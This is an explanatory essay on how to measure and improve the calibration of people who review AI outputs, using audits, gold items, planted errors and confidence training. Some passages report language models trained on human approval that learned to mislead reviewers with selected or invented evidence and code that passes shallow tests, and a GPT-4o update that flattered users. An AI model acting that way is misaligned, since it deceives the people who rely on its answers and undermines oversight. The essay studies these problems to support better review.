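A reviewer who becomes more willing to reject outputs is also overconfident overall, by 14 points. A reviewer who becomes less willing is underconfident by 8 points, although they let through 154 faulty outputs instead of 79. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would prefer the second reviewer, who misses more faults.

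The shift also makes the model's improvement look smaller than it was. The fault rate fell by nine-tenths, but the reviewer who became more willing to reject outputs went from rejecting 50% of them to 34%, a drop of only about a third.

The shift of 0.5 is only an illustration. In the blood-cell experiment, novices who had not yet received feedback shifted by about 0.13 toward reporting more cancer, which could be chance. The damage from a change in prevalence alone is more certain, because it follows from the arithmetic.

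### Standards can also drift when the work stays the same

Examination boards have long worried about rater drift, in which markers become harsher or more lenient during a marking period. Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, followed 16 trained markers for seven days as they scored the writing of 8,285 primary-school pupils. At the end, the markers scored the first day's work again. Ten of the 16 were significantly harsher or more lenient on the last day than on the first.

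This is a short period compared with a reviewer's career, but the study shows that training does not keep a person's standard stable for long. It measured each marker's severity relative to the others', so it is poorly suited to detecting drift they all shared. It also had no correct marks for comparison, so it can't show whether the markers became more or less accurate.

People who grade AI outputs may change their standards for a better reason, which is that grading shows them which criteria they need. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use a tool that helps developers set up automatic checks for a language model's outputs. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but as they graded, they added new criteria when they saw new kinds of failure and reinterpreted some of the old ones. The researchers call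 this criteria drift.

For example, somebody grading summaries may begin by checking only the facts. After 30 summaries, they notice that several leave out the main conclusion, and they start to reject summaries for that too. Their later verdicts are probably better. But they judged the early and late summaries by different criteria, so an employer can't combine the verdicts to measure how often the person was right when 90% confident. The employer would first have to settle on one set of criteria and have the person grade the early summaries again.

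The study is good evidence that criteria drift happens, but with nine participants and no answer key, it can't show how common drift is or whether it stops. Levari and colleagues' results suggest one reason to expect drift to continue. As a model stops making its worst mistakes, reviewers may start rejecting outputs for smaller ones.

### Attention falls when the AI is usually right

People who monitor a reliable machine tend to check it less, which researchers call automation complacency. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people did several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults. Participants were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught fewer when the system's reliability was constant than when it kept changing.

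Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research and found complacency in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it. They also found that it occurs mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention, so these results apply best to reviewers who are multitasking. A reviewer whose only task is checking one output at a time may be less susceptible.

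Reviewers may still have trouble concentrating. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that were present on either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, some of the apparent changes in standard in other search experiments may be lapses of attention.

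Losing attention is especially bad for calibration because it can be hard to notice. A reviewer who skims a summary and finds no errors may feel about as confident as one who reads it carefully and finds none. If both state 95% confidence, perhaps only the careful reviewer is justified.

Reviewers also gain less from careful checking as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes Bastani and Cachon's (2025) result that paying people for accuracy can become prohibitively expensive when the AI is almost always right, because they can accept its suggestions without checking them.

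Suppose that checking an item carefully takes effort a reviewer values at 50 cents, catches 80% of the AI's errors and never leads them to reject a sound answer. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking raises the reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 96%, so a bonus of $3.13 per correct verdict makes up for the effort (0.16 × $3.13 is about 50 cents). If the AI is right 99% of the time, checking raises accuracy only from 99% to 99.8%, and the bonus would have to be $62.50. A reviewer who is offered less than that and stops checking is responding sensibly to their pay, whether or not they are also lazy.

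### Approval as people gain experience with AI agents

Data from software development suggest that people approve AI actions more freely as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, a tool in which the company's model writes and runs code. Users can approve the model's actions individually or let it proceed without asking. New users let it proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the tool for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

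Experienced users also interrupted the model more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so this may not be complacency, though it looks like it. Anthropic interprets the increase as a switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That may be an efficient way to use a reliable tool. However, some of the increase would occur anyway, because users who approve every step can stop the model by refusing and have less need to interrupt.

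The figures cannot show whether experienced users caught a larger or smaller share of the model's mistakes, because nobody checked the approved actions against ground truth. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the tool, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

### Training on approval can make errors harder to see

Developers often train language models to produce outputs that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If reviewers miss some errors, the training rewards those errors as much as it rewards correct answers.

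For example, suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are correct and a reviewer approves all of them. The reviewer also catches 20 of the 40 wrong answers and approves the other 20 by mistake. The approval rate is 80%. Training can then eliminate the rejections in two ways:

| | Before training | Model corrects the 20 rejected answers | Model makes their errors undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 80 | 100 | 100 |
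| Correct | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Share of approved answers that are correct | 75% | 80% | 60% |

The approval rate rises to 100% either way, so the rate doesn't reveal which of the two happened. A reviewer who was 75% confident in each approval was perfectly calibrated before training. In the last column, the same reviewer is overconfident by 15 points without having changed.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a pattern close to the one in the last column. They trained models on questions about long texts and programming problems, then asked people to judge the answers within 3 to 10 minutes. People approved more answers from the trained models, but the models had not become better at the tasks. People also accepted incorrect answers more often, by 24.1 points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems. The trained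 models had become better at defending wrong answers, for instance with selected or invented evidence, and some of their faulty programs passed the simple tests people tried.

The time limit probably made the effect larger, since reviewers with a whole day could have run more tests. But many professional reviewers also work quickly. The training itself made the writing more misleading, so the result goes beyond the finding that people respond to confident or detailed writing.

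A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which it thought had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that it was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. This case concerned flattery more than factual errors, and the ratings may not have been the only cause, because OpenAI had made several changes at once.

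### When reviewers' decisions stand in for the truth

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, asked where repeated training on human decisions eventually leads. In their model, a company gives its experts an AI's recommendations, treats the experts' final decisions as correct, and trains the next AI to copy them. A healthcare company might do this with doctors' diagnoses because it can't afford to verify them. If the copying is perfect, then

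quality of the next AI = quality of people's decisions with the current AI

The next AI is better if people improve on the current one's recommendations, but if people make them worse, the next AI is worse too, and quality can spiral downwards. The process settles at a "stable point", where people no longer change the quality of what the AI recommends. There can be several stable points, some much worse than others. A company without ground truth can't tell which one it has reached, or even whether its system is getting better or worse.

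The researchers tested people on knapsack problems because the best answers are known. In each problem, people chose from 18 items with different weights and values to make a bag as valuable as possible without exceeding a weight limit. The researchers recruited 1,408 people to solve ten problems each and analysed the results of 1,289. They scored each solution as a percentage of the best possible value. Most of the people who got AI suggestions saw ones well below that value.

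People without suggestions averaged 90.9%. Those who saw suggestions from the worst AI, whose own solutions averaged 72%, reached 89.4%. They improved greatly on its suggestions but scored slightly lower than people without suggestions, a difference that could be due to chance. With the best AI, which averaged 92%, people reached 92.6%, an improvement too small to distinguish from zero.

Sühr and colleagues therefore estimate that a company could start with the 72% model, retrain it repeatedly on people's solutions, and end up at about 92%. This is better than people did alone, so repetition without ground truth would help here. But improvement would stop 8 points short of the best possible value, and the company couldn't detect the shortfall from its own data, because its AI would match its experts' decisions almost perfectly.

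People sometimes submitted a worse solution than the one the AI had suggested, even though the screen showed the value of both. If they had always chosen the better of the two, the stable point would have been higher. Paying for performance did not seem to help. People without AI suggestions scored about 90% whether they received no bonus or up to 20 pence for each percentage point above 70%.

The researchers trained their models on optimal solutions instead of people's answers, tested six levels of AI quality, and inferred the rest of the path without carrying out the retraining. They acknowledge that models trained on people's answers would probably follow a different path. The copying would also be imperfect.

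Knapsack problems are also unusually favourable to the reviewer, who can see what each solution is worth. Someone reviewing a diagnosis or a summary has no such number, and is more likely to replace a good answer with a bad one or to leave a bad one alone. Reviewers may also grow more confident as the system stabilises, because the AI's answers will match theirs more and more often, and people who get no feedback tend to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. But the answers would match because the AI had learned to copy the reviewers, including their mistakes.

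## How can reviewers be given ground truth, and how much do they need?

Companies and their reviewers need correct answers from an outside source, but not for every output. Checking a few dozen verdicts can reveal that a reviewer is badly overconfident, but detecting slight overconfidence takes hundreds. The results will be misleading if the checked verdicts are poorly chosen or the answer key is wrong.

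### Gold items and planted errors

Gold items, mixed in with ordinary work, are economical because an employer can establish each answer once and then use the item with every reviewer.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, used gold items on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. One in three images was a gold item. Users saw the correct answer after each gold item and got no feedback on the other images. Their leaderboard rank depended only on the gold items, but they didn't know in advance which images those were, so they had a reason to take care with all of them. The drawback is that a third of the work produces no new labels.

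Three specialists had classified the white blood cells in the images, and the researchers kept only the images on which all three agreed. This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also removes the cases that experts dispute, so people may do better on these gold items than on ordinary work.

When faults are rare, an employer may have few faulty outputs to use as gold items, but it can make more by planting errors in sound outputs. Airports do this with a system called threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, then shows the officer whether they caught it. Officers learn about misses they would otherwise almost never hear of, and they see threats more often. But the system does little to measure false alarms, and officers may come to recognise the pictures.

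In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it during a review. The researchers used these examples to train CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. CriticGPT caught more bugs than human contractors paid for code review. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless. The models are long out of date, but the second result illustrates how reviewers can miss errors when nobody checks their approvals.

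Planted errors also help estimate roughly how many genuine faults reviewers miss. Suppose an employer plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 40 of them, or 80%. They also catch 100 genuine faults. If they catch genuine faults at the same rate, there were 125 and they missed 25. Software engineers call this method error seeding. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the genuine ones, which is likely when people plant the errors they can think of. If reviewers caught only half of the genuine faults in this example, they missed 100.

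### Outcomes, tests and expert audits

Reviewers can sometimes learn whether an output was right from what happens later, such as when code they accepted crashes in use or a patient's illness becomes obvious. These outcomes take little effort to collect and come from real work, but they can arrive after the employer has already replaced the model. They also tend to cover only the outputs that reviewers accepted. And a bad outcome doesn't always mean the output was wrong, because a sound program can crash when somebody changes the server.

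Tests and proof checkers are much faster. A program can run code on a thousand inputs in seconds, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a mathematical argument. But tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose, and a proof checker shows only that a formal statement is true. A person still has to confirm that the statement means the same as the original claim.

For most other outputs, including summaries, diagnoses and legal arguments, the employer needs an expert to audit a random sample, which is expensive. The auditor should judge each output without knowing the reviewer's verdict, because an auditor who knows it may go along with it. Auditors also make mistakes, and some will be mistakes the reviewer makes too, which make the reviewer look better than they are.

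### What 200 audits can show

Suppose an auditor picks 200 accepted outputs at random and finds 30 of them faulty. The estimated error rate is 15%, with a standard error of

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.025

or 2.5 points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 20%. If the reviewer had stated 95% confidence in these acceptances, only about 10 should have been faulty. The interval excludes 5%, so the audit refutes the claim. A reviewer whose true error rate was 5% would have 30 or more faults in such a sample less than once in a million audits.

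The precision of an estimate from random audits depends almost entirely on the number of audits. Two hundred audits give nearly as precise an estimate for 200,000 acceptances as for 2,000.

An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* audits is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three:

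| Audits without a single error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A reviewer who claims to be right 99% of the time therefore needs about 300 faultless audits in a row to support the claim.

Catching an overconfident reviewer takes fewer audits if the gap is wide. The next table gives the approximate number needed for an 80% chance of detecting overconfidence, using a test that wrongly accuses a well-calibrated reviewer 5% of the time:

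| Stated confidence | Actual accuracy | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 20 |
| 90% | 80% | 70 |
| 95% | 90% | 150 |
| 99% | 98% | 800 |

These figures apply to one reviewer at one level of confidence. To tell whether each of 20 reviewers is right 80% or 90% of the time when they report 90% confidence, an employer needs about 1,400 audits. It needs more to check the verdicts they give with 60% confidence as well.

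Mistakes by the auditor matter most when the reviewer is good. If an auditor misjudges a share *a* of outputs, independently of the reviewer's errors, a reviewer with a true error rate *e* will appear to have an error rate of

*e* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *e*) × *a*

With *e* at 2% and *a* at 5%, the audit will show an apparent error rate of about 7%, and most of those apparent errors will be the auditor's mistakes. For the reviewer with 30 apparent errors in 200, solving the same formula for the true error rate gives about 11%, with an interval of roughly 6% to 17%. That interval still rules out 95% accuracy, but it would not if the auditor misjudged 6% of outputs instead of 5%.

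### Why rejected outputs need auditing too

An audit of accepted outputs can't show what share of all faults a reviewer catches, because the faults they caught are among the rejections. Suppose two reviewers each accept 800 of 1,000 outputs, and audits of their acceptances give the same result, 30 faulty in 200. The auditor then checks 100 of each reviewer's 200 rejections:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
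|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs in 200 audited acceptances | 30 | 30 |
| Sound outputs in 100 audited rejections | 40 | 4 |
| Estimated faults accepted, of 800 | 120 | 120 |
| Estimated faults rejected, of 200 | 120 | 192 |
| Share of all faults caught | 50% | 62% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 80% | 87% |

Without the second audit, the employer would have thought the two reviewers equally good and missed that Reviewer A discards about 80 sound outputs in every 1,000.

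The auditor checked a quarter of the acceptances but half of the rejections, so the overall error rate in the audit gives rejections too much weight. For Reviewer A, that rate is 70 errors in 300 audited verdicts, or 23%. Weighting the error rates for acceptances (15%) and rejections (40%) by their shares of all verdicts gives the correct estimate of 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20%.

Random audits are inefficient when faults are rare. If only 1% of accepted outputs are faulty, 200 audits will find about two, which is too few to learn what kinds of fault a reviewer misses. Planted errors are better for that. With 50 of them, an employer can estimate the share a reviewer catches to within about 11 percentage points if the reviewer catches 80%. But planted errors don't measure how common real faults are, so an employer that also wants to know that still needs random audits.

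### Giving more weight to reviewers with a good record

Once an employer has checked some answers, it can use them to decide whose judgment to trust on the rest. The most formal procedure for this is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Analysts use it when experts have to estimate uncertain quantities, such as the failure rate of a dam.

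Experts first answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For reviewers of AI outputs, a seed question might be how many of 500 summaries contained an error according to a past audit. For each question, the expert gives three numbers, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time if the expert is well calibrated.

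The analyst measures how far the actual shares *s* are from these expected shares *p*:

*I* = Σ *sᵢ* × ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With *N* seed questions, it is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*N* × *I*. Here are two reviewers who answered ten seed questions:

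| | Truth below the 5% number | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% number | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Reviewer A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Reviewer B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Reviewer B gave ranges with 90% confidence, but only 40% of them contained the truth. The model multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, so that reviewers can't earn a high weight by giving uselessly wide ones. Even if B's information score is three times A's, A still gets 99% of the weight. In practice, analysts often give no weight to an expert whose calibration score is below a cutoff.

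Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the method on 33 professional studies. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. The gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration was somewhat worse than with equal weights.

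That is reasonable evidence that a record on some seed questions predicts performance on others. It can't show that the record predicts performance on the questions analysts care about, because nobody knew the answers to those. An employer has the same problem if its gold items differ from the ordinary work.

### Correcting the numbers instead of the person

An employer can also use gold items to adjust each reviewer's stated confidence afterwards, without trying to change the reviewer. Epping and colleagues did this with two groups who judged how likely each blood cell was to be a blast, the cancerous type. For each person, they fitted a line to the gold items:

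log-odds(corrected probability) = α × log-odds(stated probability) + β

An α below 1 pulls an overconfident person's answers towards 50%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, a stated 95% becomes 81%. The other number, β, corrects a tendency to say "blast" too often or too rarely.

The researchers then averaged everyone's probabilities for each image and labelled it as a blast if the average was above 50%:

| Share of images that the group labelled correctly | Stated probabilities | Corrected probabilities |
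|---|---|---|
| 360 online novices, 5 judgments per image | 73.5% | 77.8% |
| 360 online novices, all judgments (about 74 per image) | 81.6% | 85.1% |
| 78 app users, 5 judgments per image | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| 78 app users, all judgments (about 52 per image) | 88.3% | 96.7% |

The correction hardly changed how often individuals were right, with novices averaging 65.3% before it and 65.4% after. It helped the group because overconfident people no longer outvoted people who had better grounds for their answers. An image classifier trained on the app users' corrected labels also did better on new images, at 96% against 89%.

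Very few gold items were enough for this. The novices' labels were 82.6% correct with two gold judgments per person, 84.8% with six and 85.2% with ten. The researchers were surprised that six were enough. With so few items, the formula still moved many people's answers to 50%, which in effect removed their vote. This does little harm when dozens of others have judged the same image, but the result may not apply to a reviewer who works alone. No one else's answers can replace theirs, and six gold judgments give very little evidence of whether they are right 90% or 75% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

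The correction also assumes that faults are as common in ordinary work as among the gold items. Half of the gold images were blasts. Suppose an employer fits the same formula to gold items, half of them faulty, and the formula gives an output a 70% chance of being faulty. If only 5% of ordinary outputs are faulty, the true chance is about 11%, because the odds of 7 to 3 must be multiplied by 5/95. The employer can make this adjustment itself, but it needs a random audit to find out how common faults are in ordinary work.

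### Does confidence training work?

Correcting the confidence numbers doesn't help a reviewer decide on the spot whether to look again. To make that decision better, the reviewer needs a more accurate sense of how certain to be.

*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) analyzes data from 61 people who judged which of two images was brighter, 270 times in each of eight training sessions, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They received points after every 27 judgments. For 29 people, the points depended on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. For the other 32, they depended on the difficulty level reached. The software kept everyone at about 75% correct.

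By the final session, the calibration score of the group given confidence feedback had improved from before training, and the other group's score had fallen. The improvement was about as large on a memory test that nobody had trained on. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff could not claim as much transfer for their training. Resolution on the brightness task also rose.

The calibration score was one minus the Brier score, and to compute it the researchers had to translate ratings into probabilities. They counted a rating of 1 as a 0% chance of being right and a 4 as 100%. Somebody who is right 75% of the time and gives every answer the same rating would get these scores:

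| Rating for every answer | Counted as | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.75 |

A person can raise their calibration score from 0.64 to 0.81 by rating their confidence 3 instead of 2, without getting any better at telling which answers are right. The trained group's confidence did jump in the first training session. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that such a jump improves the calibration score, but their simulations suggested that it could not explain the gain in resolution.

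Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022) doubted this and reanalysed the data in *Metacognitive Improvement*. They found that resolution improved between the untrained first session and the first training session, but after that the trained group improved no more than the control group. When training began, people also started earning points for their ratings, and the meaning of the ratings shifted. With two options, a guess is right half the time, so most people would naturally use a rating of 1 to mean 50%, but under the scoring it meant near-certainty of being wrong.

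Rouy and colleagues repeated the training with points in every session and a scale that ran from 50% to 100%. Resolution did not improve, and the data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one. But the replication was small, analysing 18 of the 69 people who started, and it compared them with the original study's control group instead of a new one. Because it tested resolution, people may still have learned to use the scale better. This would fit Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training, where nearly all of the benefit came at once.

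Haddara and Rahnev tested whether feedback works automatically, by reinforcing good responses, or by leading people to change their strategy deliberately. Seven days of being told whether they were right or wrong didn't improve people's resolution, which favours the deliberate change of strategy. If this explanation is right, reviewers need enough feedback to learn what to change, and further feedback won't help much.

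### Comparing different kinds of feedback

If the aim is to change a strategy, the content of the feedback should matter. The blood-cell study by Epping and colleagues could have tested this. Its online novices all judged 24 practice images and learned the right answer each time. Half also learned what chance their stated probability had given them of winning a $5 bonus, which rewarded good calibration. But the researchers compared the two groups only on accuracy, found no difference and pooled them, so the study can't show whether the extra information improved calibration.

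It does show that 24 marked examples were not enough to calibrate the novices, who were badly overconfident in the test that followed. Images they rated close to 100% likely to be blasts were blasts only 68% of the time, and those they rated close to 0% were blasts 28% of the time. Even the app users, who received feedback on a third of their images throughout, remained overconfident at the extremes.

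Summaries of reviewers' performance seem to work better than single answers. In the second memory experiment by Ngai and Gilbert, participants who saw their actual scores made more accurate estimates afterwards than those who only made predictions. Another group saw their scores and also read a sentence saying whether they had overestimated or underestimated themselves. The sentence brought no further improvement, presumably because participants could already see this by comparing their scores with their predictions.

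The same participants also made better decisions about when to set a reminder. Reviewers face a similar choice between trusting their own judgment and paying for a second opinion. However, the effect was small, and an earlier experiment by Engeler and Gilbert had improved people's estimates without changing their use of reminders. One difference between the experiments is that Ngai and Gilbert paid a bonus to the top-scoring half of participants.

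Ma and colleagues compared calibration feedback with two methods that don't require showing people any answers. Their 241 participants predicted from short profiles whether somebody had a high income. They all made 10 predictions to get used to the task and then 20 more under one of four conditions:

- One group had to name features of the profile that pointed the other way, and the likeliest reason for being wrong, before stating their confidence.
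- One group could bet up to 10 coins on each prediction.
- One group first made 20 extra predictions, saw the answer after each, and then saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.
- The control group just made predictions and stated their confidence.

Only betting failed to reduce the average gap between confidence and accuracy compared with the control group. The researchers suggest that participants may not have minded losing coins worth half a cent each. Betting also needs ground truth, because someone has to settle the bets, even if participants don't see their balance until the end.

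One method worked without any ground truth, but people found it the most complicated and mentally demanding. A reviewer with 300 outputs may soon start writing the same reason every time, and nobody tested whether the benefit lasts beyond 20 predictions. All three methods also raised accuracy, which makes it harder to tell whether people became better at judging themselves or just thought harder about each profile.

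People in the control group had the worst calibration, but they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people who had considered the opposite or received feedback rated theirs. An employer therefore can't find out who needs training by asking people whether their confidence is appropriate.

### Correcting self-assessment can backfire

People who learn to judge their own accuracy better don't always make better decisions. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied 249 people who answered multiple-choice logic questions with advice from an AI. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. The researchers designed a tutorial that showed people the correct answers after they had chosen, and explained why the right answer was right and why a wrong choice was wrong.

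The tutorial brought people's self-assessments much closer to their actual performance. People who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underestimated themselves became significantly worse at deciding when to rely on it and at the task itself. Across all participants, the improvement in reliance and performance was too small to distinguish from chance.

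He et al. suggest that the tutorial led some people to think they were better than the AI. Before it, they had underestimated themselves and followed the AI's advice, which was the wrong reason to follow it but often gave a good result. Learning that you are right more often than you thought isn't enough to tell you when to rely on the AI. You also need to know how often the AI is right, particularly when you disagree with it.

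An employer could use the same audits to tell a reviewer how often the AI is right when the two disagree. Suppose the AI was right in 65 of 100 audited disagreements. A reviewer who knows this has a reason to look again before overruling the AI, however good their own record is.

### True feedback can still give a false picture

Feedback can mislead people even when all of it is true. *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence* (Katyal, Huys and colleagues, 2025) showed this in two experiments with 230 and 278 people. Participants judged which of two kinds of berry was more numerous, or which fruit they had seen before. The software kept their accuracy at about 71%. Occasionally, an "auditor" appeared and told them whether their last answer was right. In some rounds the auditor appeared mostly after correct answers, and in others mostly after mistakes.

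At the end of each round, participants estimated how well they had done. In both experiments, their estimates were almost 1.8 standard deviations higher after mostly positive feedback than after mostly negative feedback, although their accuracy was the same. Their confidence in individual answers barely changed during these rounds, with a detectable difference only in the second experiment.

Some of the effect lasted into the early part of the next round, which had no feedback, and influenced people's confidence in individual answers, even when they had switched from berries to remembering fruit.

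Ordinary workplaces often produce feedback like this. Suppose a reviewer judges 170 of 200 outputs correctly. If a manager tells them about 20 of their 30 mistakes and praises 10 of their correct verdicts, two-thirds of the feedback is about mistakes, although their error rate is only 15%. A manager who dislikes giving bad news can make the reviewer seem more accurate than they are. Selecting verdicts for audit at random prevents both distortions, provided that the reviewer hears the result of every audit, including the unremarkable ones.

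In the same experiments, people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression responded to the auditor as much as anyone else did, but feeling sure of their answers raised their overall estimate of their performance less than it did for others. Such reviewers could remain underconfident through years of good work, so a fair sample of audited verdicts may be especially useful to them.

### Errors in the answer key

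An answer key can be wrong even after experts have checked it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers screened by hand to make it a fair test of AI models. To solve a problem, a model must write code that passes the problem's tests. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of these problems, which models had often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

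The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because the auditors chose 138 that they expected to be faulty. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full set was faulty, even if every other problem was sound. For years, some apparent model failures were caused by faulty tests.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts, also contained many errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Even specialists without time pressure evidently make many mistakes when the material is hard enough, so an employer writing gold items for difficult reviews should expect mistakes too.

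Errors in an answer key do more damage when reviewers learn from it. If 10% of gold items have the wrong answer, a reviewer who is always right will score 90%, and their justified confidence will look like overconfidence. If they trust the feedback, they will start to doubt correct verdicts or learn to repeat the key's mistakes, which an employer that pays by gold score would reward.

OpenAI found its flawed tests by looking at problems that good models kept failing, and the same approach works for gold items. If reviewers who do well on other gold items keep missing one, somebody should recheck its answer. This won't find items where the reviewers and the key make the same mistake, because nobody appears to fail those. To find them, the employer also has to audit a random sample of the gold items, using experts who haven't seen the existing answers.
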